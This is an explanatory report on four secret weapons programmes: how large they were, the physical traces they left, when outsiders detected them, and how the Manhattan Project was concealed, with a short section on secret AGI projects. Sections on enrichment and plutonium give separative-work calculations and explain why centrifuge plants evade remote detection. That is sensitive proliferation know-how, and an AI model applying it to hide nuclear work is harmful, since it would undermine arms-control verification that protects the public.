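# Historical secret megaprojects and how they were detected or missed

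## The four programmes and what it means to detect a secret project

A secret megaproject is a state programme that employs thousands of people and whose existence or purpose the state hides. The best-documented examples are twentieth-century weapons programmes, which governments hid from enemies and often from allies, international inspectors and their own citizens. Four have left unusually full records because archives opened, insiders talked or inspectors later visited the plants. They are the Manhattan Project in the United States, Biopreparat in the Soviet Union, the Dimona reactor in Israel, and Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991.

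### The four programmes

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs. It grew out of a small committee that President Franklin Roosevelt set up in 1939, after Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard urged him to have the government look into uranium. Several unproductive years followed, according to *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013), before encouraging British calculations led the government to enlarge the work and hand it to the Army. The Nuclear Museum, a US museum of atomic history, gives 13 August 1942 as the project's official start. General Leslie Groves ran it. Soviet intelligence had sources inside the project during the war, while the American public heard of it only on 6 August 1945, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. A civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the plants at the start of 1947.

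Israel's project began in 1955 as a secret feasibility study. David Ben-Gurion, newly back in office as prime minister, asked Shimon Peres, director general of the defence ministry, to find out how Israel could build the means to make nuclear explosives. In October 1957 Peres signed an agreement with France for a large plutonium-producing reactor, and construction started near Dimona in the Negev desert. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) uses declassified records to reconstruct how the US government heard of the site in the summer of 1960 and judged that December that it was for weapons. The programme has no end date. Israel secretly assembled its first nuclear devices on the eve of the 1967 war, according to the history site Bunk, and President Nixon later accepted the country's nuclear status as long as it stayed secret.

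Biopreparat was officially a pharmaceutical enterprise, but the Soviet leadership founded it in the early 1970s to develop biological weapons, such as antibiotic-resistant plague, and to prepare factories that could mass-produce them in wartime. The Ministry of Defence also ran its own laboratories. According to Tucker's *Bioweapons from Russia* (1999), an article in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme's full magnitude came to light only when senior scientists defected to the West in 1989 and 1992. In April 1992, Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that an offensive programme existed and ordered it dismantled. Seven years later, Tucker was still urging Washington to press Moscow for more openness about both the old programme and the defensive research Russia was then conducting.

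Iraq's programme became secret after Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak research reactor outside Baghdad in June 1981. The Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission, and later an organisation under the industry ministry, set out to make bomb material from uranium instead. Foreign governments suspected that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb, but they missed the main effort until mid-1991, when inspectors entered the country after its defeat in the Gulf War. Coalition bombing had already stopped the work, and the inspectors supervised the destruction of the remaining plants under a United Nations Security Council resolution.

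### Detection and detection lag

Detection means that a named outside party learns that a programme exists, what it is for, how large it is, or how far it has got. The same party can learn these things years apart.

The United States learned of the reactor at Dimona about four months before it reached a judgement on the reactor's purpose. In late July 1960 an employee of an American company told the US embassy in Tel Aviv that French personnel were building a 60-megawatt power reactor near Beersheba, which implied a civilian purpose. On 8 December a Special National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgement by the US intelligence agencies, concluded that "plutonium production for weapons is at least one major purpose" of the complex. The agencies expected some weapons-grade plutonium in 1963 or 1964, and possibly as early as 1962.

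Outsiders often discover a secret programme before they learn its scale. A visitor can photograph one building, but it usually takes an insider to count all the institutes, factories and test sites. In the Soviet case, Biopreparat was already more than fifteen years old when that insider arrived.

Intelligence agencies can also lose knowledge they once had. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) published a December 1960 report in which a US committee on atomic intelligence stated flatly that Dimona would include a plutonium extraction plant and that the project was weapons-related. Every known American report from then until the late 1960s treated the question of the extraction plant as open. It is therefore too simple to say that the United States "knew" from 1960 onward, because the agencies as a whole did not retain the committee's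 correct conclusion.

A claim that a secret project was detected must also say who detected it. The Soviet Union knew about the Manhattan Project while Germany and Japan did not. According to the Nuclear Museum, Soviet spies held positions of trust in the project and passed on information about the bomb's design, but neither Germany nor Japan infiltrated it. The state keeping the secret may not know who has learned it. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) reports, from a then newly declassified page, that American officials writing the project's internal history in 1944 still believed prompt investigation had stopped any substantial leak to foreign spies.

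Detection lag is the time from a programme's start to the moment when a given outside party knew its purpose with confidence. Dating either event takes judgement. According to Cohen and Burr, the United States discovered Dimona more than five years after Israel decided to seek a weapons option, more than three years after the agreement with France, and two years or more after digging began. A figure quoted without its starting event can therefore mislead by a factor of two. The lag also depends on the outside party, and for France, which supplied the reactor, it was zero.

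The length of the lag matters because a young programme is easier to stop. Cohen and Burr argue that if the United States had found Dimona two years earlier, or perhaps even one, the project might not have survived. In their view, Washington could have pressed France, and also Norway, which sold Israel the heavy water for the reactor. Nobody can test this claim, but the reasoning is plausible, because in 1958 Israel had a contract and a building site, and foreign governments could still withhold most of what it lacked.

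### Two routes to bomb material

Three of the four programmes were nuclear, and for each the hard part was obtaining the explosive material. An atomic bomb works by a chain reaction, in which every atom that splits releases neutrons that split more atoms. Only a few substances sustain this reaction fast enough to explode. The two that matter in practice are uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and each is produced in a different kind of plant.

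Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which will not sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and bomb designers want about 90. The two forms are chemically almost identical, so ordinary chemical treatment cannot separate them, and engineers have to exploit a difference in weight of little more than one per cent. One machine for doing so, the calutron, turns uranium into a beam of electrically charged atoms, or ions, and sends the beam through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the paths of the lighter ions more sharply, so the two forms land in separate collectors. Engineers call this method electromagnetic isotope separation. Other plants force uranium gas through porous barriers thousands of times, or spin it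 in fast centrifuges. All these methods can make either fuel for power stations or material for bombs, depending mainly on how long the operators continue enriching.

Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a state has to make it in a reactor. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it turns into plutonium-239 over several days. The first reactor, which started up in Chicago on 2 December 1942, showed the Manhattan Project's scientists that this method was workable. A reactor that uses heavy water or very pure graphite to slow its neutrons can run on natural uranium, so its owner doesn't need to enrich the fuel. This is why heavy water is so prominent in the history of Dimona.

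The plutonium is then inside used fuel that is far too radioactive to handle directly, so workers behind thick shielding dissolve the fuel in acid and separate the plutonium chemically, a step known as reprocessing. A reactor without a reprocessing plant can be used for electricity, research or medical isotopes, but not for a bomb. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified records, therefore lists a production reactor and a plutonium separation plant as the two components that this type of weapons programme requires. An outsider who can see a reactor dome but cannot tell whether there is a separation plant nearby knows that the project exists but not what it is for.

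The Manhattan Project took both routes at once, and the United States dropped one bomb of each kind on Japan. Israel chose plutonium, while Iraq put most of its effort into enrichment after losing its reactor. Biological weapons need nothing comparable, because a laboratory can take a dangerous microbe from nature and grow it in the sort of fermenter used to make vaccines or animal feed. Tucker points out that, unlike bomb material, the product gives off no telltale radiation.

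### What the treaties forbid

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which took effect in 1970, lets the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons. All other members promise never to make or acquire any. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), this treaty and related regional treaties prohibit all but ten states from acquiring nuclear weapons, and five of those ten are the recognised nuclear powers.

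Members without nuclear weapons must also accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The treaty allows a state to carry out enrichment or reprocessing for peaceful purposes if it reports the material and lets inspectors examine it. It therefore matters a great deal whether a site is declared, meaning that the state has reported it to the inspectors, or undeclared.

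The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapon for all its members. They may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, nor the weapons to deliver them. But the drafters provided for no inspectors and no accounting. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto. Even inspectors would have had difficulty telling permitted work from prohibited work, because the same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon. Tucker observes that the difference between offensive and defensive research is largely one of intent.

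Of the four programmes, only the Soviet and Iraqi ones violated treaties their governments had joined. The Soviet Union helped draft the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and was expanding its biological programme as the ban came into force. Iraq ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its declared sites throughout the 1980s. The Manhattan Project ended before either treaty existed, and Israel, which began Dimona in the 1950s, never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

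### Why the cases come up in debates about AI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at every mental task. The commission's chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), calls for multiyear government contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies and for the highest priority rating in defence procurement. The recommendation does not mention secrecy, which Wellerstein regards as the policy that affected every part of the original Manhattan Project. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, predicts that the leaders of any AGI project will try to hide it, partly for fear of being shut down,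 and compares them with the men who kept the bomb from Congress. Fortune (2025) reported that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and two co-authors argued against such a government push and proposed deterrence and transparency instead. States could also pledge to run no such project in secret. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which falls well short of such a pledge, according to Berkowitz's report of the agreement, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). One proposed treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), lists covert state-backed projects by its own members among the ways it could fail. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that mutual restraint holds only if each country can act soon enough once the other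 secretly moves ahead, and that slow detection reduces the time left to act.

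## How large the programmes were and what physical traces they left

A programme's footprint is the people, money, electricity, buildings and materials it needs to run. A signature is an observable trace of that footprint, such as a warm roof, a new power line or a particle in the air. The four programmes differed enormously in their footprints and signatures.

Wellerstein (2013) took the head counts in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* from a once-secret personnel report. Ord (2022) worked out the project's cost in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* collects several competing estimates for the Soviet programme. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* relies mainly on the findings of United Nations inspectors.

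| | Manhattan Project | Soviet biological programme | Israel (Dimona) | Iraq before 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at peak | 125,310 contractor employees, per Wellerstein | 25,000 to 32,000, plus about 10,000 in Defence Ministry laboratories, per the Federation of American Scientists | No official figure | No agreed figure |
| People in all | About 485,000 by August 1945 | Unknown | No official figure | No agreed figure |
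| Cost | $1.83 billion to August 1945, per Ord | Records still classified | No official figure | No agreed figure |
| Sites | 3 main sites | From 20 to at least 47 | 1 main complex | At least 7, per the Wisconsin Project |
| Energy | A 238-megawatt power station for one plant | Nothing distinctive | Reactor announced at 24 megawatts of heat | No agreed figure |
| Scarce materials | About 500 tonnes of uranium and 2,000 tonnes of graphite for the plutonium route | None comparable | Heavy water | Special steel and carbon fibre for centrifuges |

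The usual figure for the Manhattan Project, about 125,000 people, is the payroll for June 1944. By the end of 1946, the project's contractors had made about 610,000 hires, and more than 560,000 people had left. Many left when construction finished, but workers also quit or lost their jobs throughout the war. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, a fifth of construction workers left in an average month, and resignations outnumbered dismissals three to one. Illness was the most common reason for resigning.

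Wellerstein estimated how many people were hired during the war by assuming that the contractors had to replace about 17 per cent of the workforce each month, a rate that roughly reproduces the recorded number of hires. Subtracting everyone hired after August 1945 leaves about 485,000 hires. The number of individuals may be a little lower, since a worker who left and came back counts as two hires. Ord puts the labour at around 220,000 person-years, which implies an average stay of five to six months. By the end of the war, several hundred thousand people had seen some part of the project and left.

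The $1.83 billion includes $76 million for adapting bombers and training their crews. The full sum equalled nine days of American war spending. Most higher totals include spending up to a later date. Monthly accounts reproduced under Wellerstein's article, for example, reach $2.19 billion by the end of 1946. About two thirds of the money went into construction. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where factories enriched uranium, took 60 per cent of the budget, and Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, took 4 per cent.

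Estimates of the Soviet programme's size vary partly because they cover different parts of it. Biopreparat was only the civilian arm, and a Federation of American Scientists page lists some forty research and production facilities for it, about a dozen of them major complexes. For the wider programme, the same page gives 25,000 to 32,000 people in a network of 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes, plus about 10,000 in the Defence Ministry's own laboratories. It also quotes a separate estimate of more than 40,000 workers, 9,000 of them scientists, at 47 or more sites. The two estimates for the wider programme agree fairly well on staff but not on sites. The first may count some Defence Ministry staff twice, because the page describes the network of 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes as both military and civilian. Roughly half of Biopreparat's people worked on cures and antidotes, so the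 number developing weapons was smaller than any of these totals.

Better figures may not be available for a long time. Zilinskas (2016) notes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that all the official documents remain classified. Outsiders' knowledge comes from people who worked in the programme's civilian arm, where even managers lacked the clearances to learn about high-level decisions.

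Iraq's scientists worked in four groups under one department of the country's Atomic Energy Commission, at Tuwaitha, Tarmiya and at least five other sites. South Africa better shows how small a nuclear weapons programme can be. According to the National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, its secret weapons programme reportedly built six bombs with 1,000 people in all and never more than 300 at once. Thousands more probably worked in uranium mining, processing and enrichment, which South Africa did not keep secret.

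### The energy behind one bomb

Much of the difference in size between nuclear programmes comes from how they make their bomb material. For enrichment, engineers measure the task in separative work units (SWU). The unit expresses how much sorting of light atoms from heavy ones a plant has to do. It is not a unit of energy, and a given job takes the same number of units whichever machine does it. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, give the formula:

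separative work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln[x / (1 − x)]

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. Suppose a plant makes one kilogram of uranium at 93 per cent from natural uranium at 0.7 per cent, and leaves 0.3 per cent in the waste. The same amount of uranium-235 must come out as goes in, so the plant needs 232 kilograms of feed and discards 231. The formula then gives 202 units.

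In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, Holdren gets the same result from a commercial calculator. He estimates that the uranium in an implosion bomb, which squeezes its core with explosives, weighs about 25 kilograms, so one bomb takes about 5,000 units. A simpler gun-type bomb, like the one the United States dropped on Hiroshima, needs roughly twice as much.

The electricity needed for each unit depends on the enrichment method. Gaseous diffusion, the porous-barrier method, uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per unit, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. At that rate, one bomb's worth takes 12.5 gigawatt-hours, or 1.4 megawatts running for a year. The 2,500 figure may be slightly low, because Physics Today reported in 1973 that the American diffusion plants drew 6,000 megawatts to produce 17.2 million units a year, or about 3,050 kilowatt-hours each.

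A centrifuge plant using 100 kilowatt-hours per unit needs only 0.5 gigawatt-hours for the same bomb, or 57 kilowatts averaged over a year. The World Nuclear Association gives 40 to 50 kilowatt-hours per unit for centrifuges and Holdren gives 100 to 150, so the load could be anywhere from about 23 to 86 kilowatts, which is still tiny for an industrial building.

These averages understate the footprint of a diffusion plant, because nobody can build a small one. Wood and colleagues give a separation factor of no more than 1.004, so each stage raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.4 per cent. Weapons-grade uranium requires a ratio nearly 1,900 times the natural one. At 0.4 per cent per stage, compounded, a plant needs at least 1,900 stages in series to produce any bomb material. Even first-generation centrifuges need only 30 to 40 stages.

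K-25, the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, was a mile long and cost $512 million, according to the Nuclear Museum. Its power station was rated at 238 megawatts, compared with 132 for the nearby Norris Dam, according to the K-25 History Center's *Power House Area / S-50*. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014), in a passage reprinted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), compares K-25 with a later centrifuge plant. K-25 covered 44 acres and employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that supplied one bomb a year, fit in a school cafeteria and ran off a diesel generator, for perhaps $20 million. The Manhattan Project's engineers had also tried centrifuges, but they lacked bearings that were reliable at such high speeds.

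Popular accounts exaggerate how much electricity Oak Ridge used. General Kenneth Nichols, the project's district engineer, wrote that it consumed nearly one-seventh of the power generated in the United States, and the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside* still quotes him. *Correcting a Persistent Manhattan Project Statistical Error* checks the claim against wartime records and rejects it. Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, puts 1 per cent of national generation at 227 million kilowatt-hours a month and plots consumption at Y-12, the calutron plant, below that line. K-25's power station at full output would have generated about 174 million a month, also less than 1 per cent. A foreign analyst would have struggled to notice either plant from national electricity statistics alone.

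Plutonium producers cannot avoid generating heat by finding a better machine, because the reaction that makes the plutonium also makes the heat. Splitting one gram of uranium-235 releases about one megawatt-day, the heat from a one-megawatt source running for 24 hours. In a reactor fuelled with natural uranium, each atom that splits also leads on average to slightly less than one new atom of plutonium, so operators get roughly one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day. The National Academies expect a reactor of about 250 megawatts to make 80 kilograms a year, which matches this rate if the reactor runs for 320 days.

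The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a first bomb. Producing that much releases 8,000 megawatt-days of heat, or 22 megawatts for a year. That is about fifteen times the average power needed to enrich uranium for one bomb by diffusion, and nearly 400 times that needed with centrifuges.

In December 1960 Ben-Gurion told Israel's parliament that the Dimona reactor would produce 24 megawatts. By the same rule, a reactor of that power running without a break would make just under 9 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about one bomb. The American embassy had heard a figure of 60 megawatts that summer, which would give 22 kilograms. Later published estimates range up to about 150 megawatts, which would give 55 kilograms, enough for six bombs. Shutdowns for maintenance and refuelling would lower all three plutonium figures. An outsider who had identified the reactor but accepted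 the announced power could therefore have underestimated the arsenal several times over.

### What each kind of plant gives off

A reactor has to release its heat into a river, the sea or the air, where infrared sensors on satellites can detect it. The National Academies therefore consider it practically impossible to hide plutonium production on the scale of ten bombs a year, which generates as much heat as a small city. Satellites have also detected much smaller reactors. In 1986 the United States confirmed that North Korea had started up a small reactor when satellites showed steam rising from its cooling tower. But a reactor produces no heat until it starts running, so in the summer of 1960 Dimona, which was still under construction, could be detected only from its buildings, traffic and workforce.

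Reprocessing plants release a distinctive radioactive gas, krypton-85, when workers dissolve used fuel in acid. The gas hardly reacts with anything, so chemical filters do not stop it. Operators can trap it only by extreme measures, such as chilling the whole exhaust until the krypton condenses. An IAEA study group estimated in 1999 that a sampler could detect krypton from a small secret plant more than 100 kilometres downwind in stable weather. The group thought 26 sampling stations would probably be enough to cover the parts of the Middle East where a state could plausibly run such a plant. Detection is harder near civilian reprocessing plants, which release the same gas.

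Diffusion plants are conspicuous for their size, power supply and cooling. Wood and colleagues estimate that the plants use 10,000 watts per square metre of floor, nearly all of which becomes heat. The plant at Paducah, Kentucky, circulated 500 million gallons of water a day, according to Physics Today. Diffusion and calutron plants also release far more uranium particles than centrifuge plants do. The National Academies therefore thought it highly unlikely that a state would choose either method for secret work if it could get centrifuges. Iraq, however, put most of its effort into calutrons.

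A centrifuge plant has almost none of these signatures. It uses about 160 watts per square metre, roughly as much as a commercial kitchen, so infrared cameras cannot distinguish it from nearby buildings. Most of its pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so a crack lets air in and very little uranium out. The IAEA group estimated that a plant making one bomb's worth a year would release between 0.01 and 1 gram of enriched uranium. Wood and colleagues conclude that nobody could detect this from more than a few kilometres away, so air sampling will not find a plant whose location is unknown.

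Searchers may find it easier to detect the chemical plant that makes uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, than the centrifuges themselves. Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols Produced by UF6*, suggests sampling the air for the fine uranium particles that form when this gas escapes. His estimates of how much a small plant would release are rough because few data exist. The steps after enrichment are harder to detect than enrichment itself. A state willing to take safety risks can assemble bombs in almost any large building, and detectors pick up the radiation from a stored weapon only within about 100 metres.

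Particles become much more useful once inspectors are inside a suspect building. Inspectors wipe a wall or a tank with filter paper, and a laboratory measures the mix of uranium or plutonium isotopes in the dust. The result can show whether anyone there has separated plutonium or enriched uranium, and to what level. The National Academies judge that this method would very probably expose any significant secret operation, but someone must first tell the inspectors which site to visit.

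People can reveal where a secret site is, and every programme needs some people, whatever machinery it uses. The National Academies estimate that even an experienced state would need at least several hundred people for a completely secret nuclear programme, and any one of them could expose it. They expect insiders to be more useful for finding secret production than for finding hidden stocks of finished bombs, because production involves more people.

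Biological weapons work gives off almost nothing that a distant sensor can identify, and its buildings can pass for a vaccine factory. Soviet scientists often did offensive and defensive research in the same institutes, according to Zilinskas. The work left detectable traces mainly through accidents and open-air weapons tests, which the military held on a remote island in the Aral Sea. In the early 1970s smallpox virus drifted from a test there to a research ship and infected a scientist on board. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk. Outbreaks like these could be signs of dangerous work nearby, but they did not reveal its scale. Vladimir Pasechnik, who in 1989 became the first scientist to defect from Biopreparat, described an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

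## How the Manhattan Project was hidden from the public, Congress and the Axis

The Manhattan Project was too big to hide completely. Local people could see the construction at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and hundreds of thousands of workers came and went. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official US history, security officers thought it more realistic to protect the scientific ideas, industrial methods and military purpose than to hide the whole project.

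### Compartmentation and cover

General Groves called compartmentation "the very heart of security". Employees could have only the minimum classified information their jobs required. Managers divided them into small teams and forbade each team to discuss or inspect the others' work. The Army applied the same rule to its suppliers, dividing up the blueprints of the production plants so that no one person could see much of the design. Firms that made equipment could not assemble it in the same place, and plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several suppliers.

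Most workers did not know what their plant produced. At the calutron plant, officials gave some workers a plausible but false account of the process and the product. Security staff also assigned code names. Los Alamos was Site Y, plutonium was 94, and the physicist Arthur Compton was A. H. Comas. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr appears in a 1944 security memo as "Nicholas Baker", according to Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*.

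Many of the scientists hated these rules. Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, complaining that the policy meant doing a hard job "with three hands tied behind your back". Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that compartmentation had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, because nobody had put together what separate groups knew about producing uranium-235. Nobody can test that figure, and the mistake he described seems to date from before the Army took over. Groves believed the policy sped up the work by making people "stick to their knitting". James Franck, a project physicist, conceded in September 1945 that the officers had been right to be unrelenting, but he thought the policy had wasted a lot of talent and time.

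### Press censorship

Wartime press censorship in the United States was voluntary. The Office of Censorship circulated lists of topics to avoid and rebuked editors who printed them, but it could not fine anyone, as Wellerstein (2013) explains in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*. When Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, proposed in February 1943 to add atomic energy to the list, Groves and the head of Army intelligence feared that listing it would do more harm than good. They agreed only when a former newspaper editor at the Office of Censorship insisted that there was no other way to keep the subject out of print.

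On 28 June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atom smashing or atomic fission, military uses of heavy water or cyclotrons, or any of eight substances, including uranium and plutonium. The request went to 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and every radio station in the country, according to the New York Review of Science Fiction's *Beyond "Deadline"* (2017). William Consodine, a project official quoted on Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data, wrote that many journalists knew the secret and that many others "could have guessed it from the Censorship directive, but did not guess".

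Complete silence about Oak Ridge and Hanford would have made local people more curious, so the censors let nearby papers print harmless local news. At Hanford, where the government forced about 1,200 residents to move, Colonel Franklin Matthias promised the newspapers that if they held back, he would make sure they got the story when it broke. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Media Censorship* quotes him as saying he kept that promise on the day of the Hiroshima bombing. Los Alamos was more isolated, and officials tried to keep it out of the papers altogether. Project staff checked some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for slips.

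### Money and Congress

Congress has to approve federal spending, and its committees normally ask what the money is for. In December 1942 Bush warned Roosevelt that defending a request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" of the project. As Wellerstein recounts, the early money came from discretionary funds that Roosevelt controlled. Later the War Department drew on two large, vaguely named parts of its budget, one for the Corps of Engineers and one called "Expediting Production".

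By early 1944 officials expected to need at least $600 million for the coming financial year, and they decided they had to tell a few legislators why. On 18 February Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives on the bomb's history, cost and likely power. In June Stimson and Bush briefed four senators. These seven, out of 531 members of Congress, agreed to help get the money approved without revealing its purpose.

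The other members of Congress could still see that something very expensive was going on. In February 1945, according to Robert Patterson's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), members were hearing about the project from their constituents and rumours of waste were spreading. Patterson, who was Stimson's deputy, had just told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far. He then declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee did not object.

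Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman on the appropriations committee, was harder to satisfy. Patterson had already talked him out of visiting a site about a year earlier. On 24 February 1945 Engel said he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson told him and two colleagues that this was the country's most important secret project and that he did not know its nature himself. He also reproached Engel for dictating a letter about it to a stenographer. The two colleagues suggested showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads, housing and factories, and Patterson recommended this to Stimson. After Stimson promised him a visit to some of the project's installations, Engel agreed not to raise the matter on the House floor. In May, Groves guided Engel and four other committee members on a two-day visit to Oak Ridge, and they came back ready to support the budget.

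Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war production, also asked about the project. The War Department refused to let the committee visit Hanford, and Truman told Stimson that knowing the plant had a specific secret purpose was enough. Roosevelt did not tell Truman about the bomb even after he became vice president. Truman learned what the project was only after Roosevelt died in April 1945.

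Congress as a whole therefore knew that the project existed and roughly what it cost, but not what it was for. Its members had the power to find out, but nearly all of them held back out of wartime deference.

### What leaked

Groves commissioned an official record, the Manhattan District History, in late 1944. Its security volume became public in 2014. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes the volume's totals in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*: over 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people, about 100 suspected espionage cases and about 200 suspected sabotage cases.

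Most of the 1,500 leaks involved careless talk or handling of papers. Gizmodo's *Secrets of the Manhattan Project Leaked 1500 Times During World War II* retells several from the same volume. An employee of an engineering firm left a highly secret file in Pennsylvania Station in New York after stopping to telephone his wife. A secretary at Oak Ridge wrote to her uncle that "the product" would soon end the war, then dropped the letter on a bus. Agents also investigated several clergymen who had preached on the energy in uranium-235, and traced their sermons to a religious pamphlet unrelated to the project.

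Investigators never traced any sabotage to an enemy agent. When they found nails driven through the covering of power cables at the gaseous diffusion plant, the evidence pointed to disgruntled employees. Some of the suspected espionage was real, but it was Soviet. The totals also include only what security officers noticed, and the officers did not learn until after the war that Klaus Fuchs and others at Los Alamos had been passing secrets to Moscow.

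Some leaks appeared in print. In March 1944 the magazine Astounding published "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill about an atomic bomb in a war between the Sixa and the Seilla (Axis and Allies spelled backwards). Security agents visited the magazine. Its editor, John W. Campbell, convinced them that Cartmill had used only material available in public libraries, according to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Cartmill, Cleve*. The fan magazine Scientifictionist (1946) reported that Campbell also argued that the enemy would notice if atomic stories suddenly vanished from Astounding.

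The same month, the Cleveland Press ran an article titled "Forbidden City" by John Raper, a columnist who had been on holiday in New Mexico. Raper named Los Alamos, put its population at 5,000 to 6,000 and identified J. Robert Oppenheimer as the man in charge. He also described armed guards, reports of huge explosions and a rule that no mechanic could finish a piece of work himself. Wellerstein considers this the worst press leak of the war. Groves stopped Time magazine from following it up and considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

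Raper had found the laboratory but had no idea what it was for. He passed on local guesses about poison gas, new explosives and a beam that would stop the engines of German aircraft. Cartmill's story described the weapon but gave no hint that anyone was building it in New Mexico. A reader needed both pieces and a reason to connect them, since the United States had many secret military sites in 1944 and most had nothing to do with uranium.

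The official history describes a naval lieutenant who guessed the project's purpose. At a dinner party in March 1945, he wondered aloud when "we would use the atomic bomb" and added that several thousand people were working on it in Tennessee. Agents found that nobody had told him. He had heard a lecture at Harvard in 1942 on the possibilities of atomic power and had since read magazine articles about it. He said that anyone who travelled for the government knew there was a great secret project in Tennessee, and he had assumed it was for atomic power. Thousands of people knew as much as he did about the site, but he also had an idea of what such a site might be for.

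### What Germany and Japan knew

German intelligence had very few reliable people in the United States to collect such fragments. The best evidence of what German scientists knew comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where the British held ten of them in 1945 and secretly recorded their conversations. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) goes through the transcripts. On 4 August, before the bombing of Hiroshima, Walther Gerlach, who had helped to administer the German work, recalled telling a British officer that he had known "absolutely nothing" about enemy uranium research. When news of the bombing came, Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist, suggested that some American dilettante had bluffed the authorities. The men accepted that the bomb was real only after hearing the official announcement on the BBC.

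The recordings are hard to interpret because only an English translation survives, the scientists may have suspected they were being recorded, and Kurt Diebner, who ran a separate research group, said almost nothing about the news. Wellerstein still concludes that most of the ten were genuinely astonished.

Some hints reached Germany. Heisenberg had an informant in Switzerland who once correctly reported that the Americans had built a new heavy-water plant. In August 1944 a German physics magazine reprinted a Swedish newspaper's report from London that the United States was working on a uranium bomb, but the report also made the absurd claim that five kilograms would blast a hole 40 kilometres in radius.

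Heisenberg recalled twenty years later that in July 1944 an aide to Hermann Göring asked him about a message from Lisbon, which warned that the Americans would drop an atomic bomb on Dresden within six weeks unless Germany sued for peace. He replied that this was extremely unlikely, because the bomb would take an enormous industrial effort and he could not imagine that the Americans had already made it. That effort was in fact well under way, and the project's payroll had peaked the month before. Wellerstein (2013) suggests in *Heisenberg's Dresden story* that the warning may have been a garbled version of Groves's disinformation. In June 1944 Groves had used captured German agents, who had come through Portugal, to report that American atomic research was a minor academic affair. The dates and places fit, but there is no direct evidence for the link.

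In February 1945 the FBI received German questions through a radio station it secretly controlled. The Germans wanted to know where the Americans made heavy water, how laboratories shielded workers from neutrons, and how to coat uranium rods. None of the questions concerned enrichment. Whoever wrote them was apparently trying to build a reactor, and did not know that huge reactors using graphite instead of heavy water were already running at Hanford.

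Wellerstein attributes the Axis's ignorance largely to its own weak intelligence work in the United States, but better spies might not have been enough. Popp and Reed, who studied whether Germany could have built nuclear weapons, find that its scientists never worked out how an atomic bomb would function. The scientists also believed they were ahead of everyone else, so they had little reason to take reports of American progress seriously. Both explanations make Groves's methods look less impressive.

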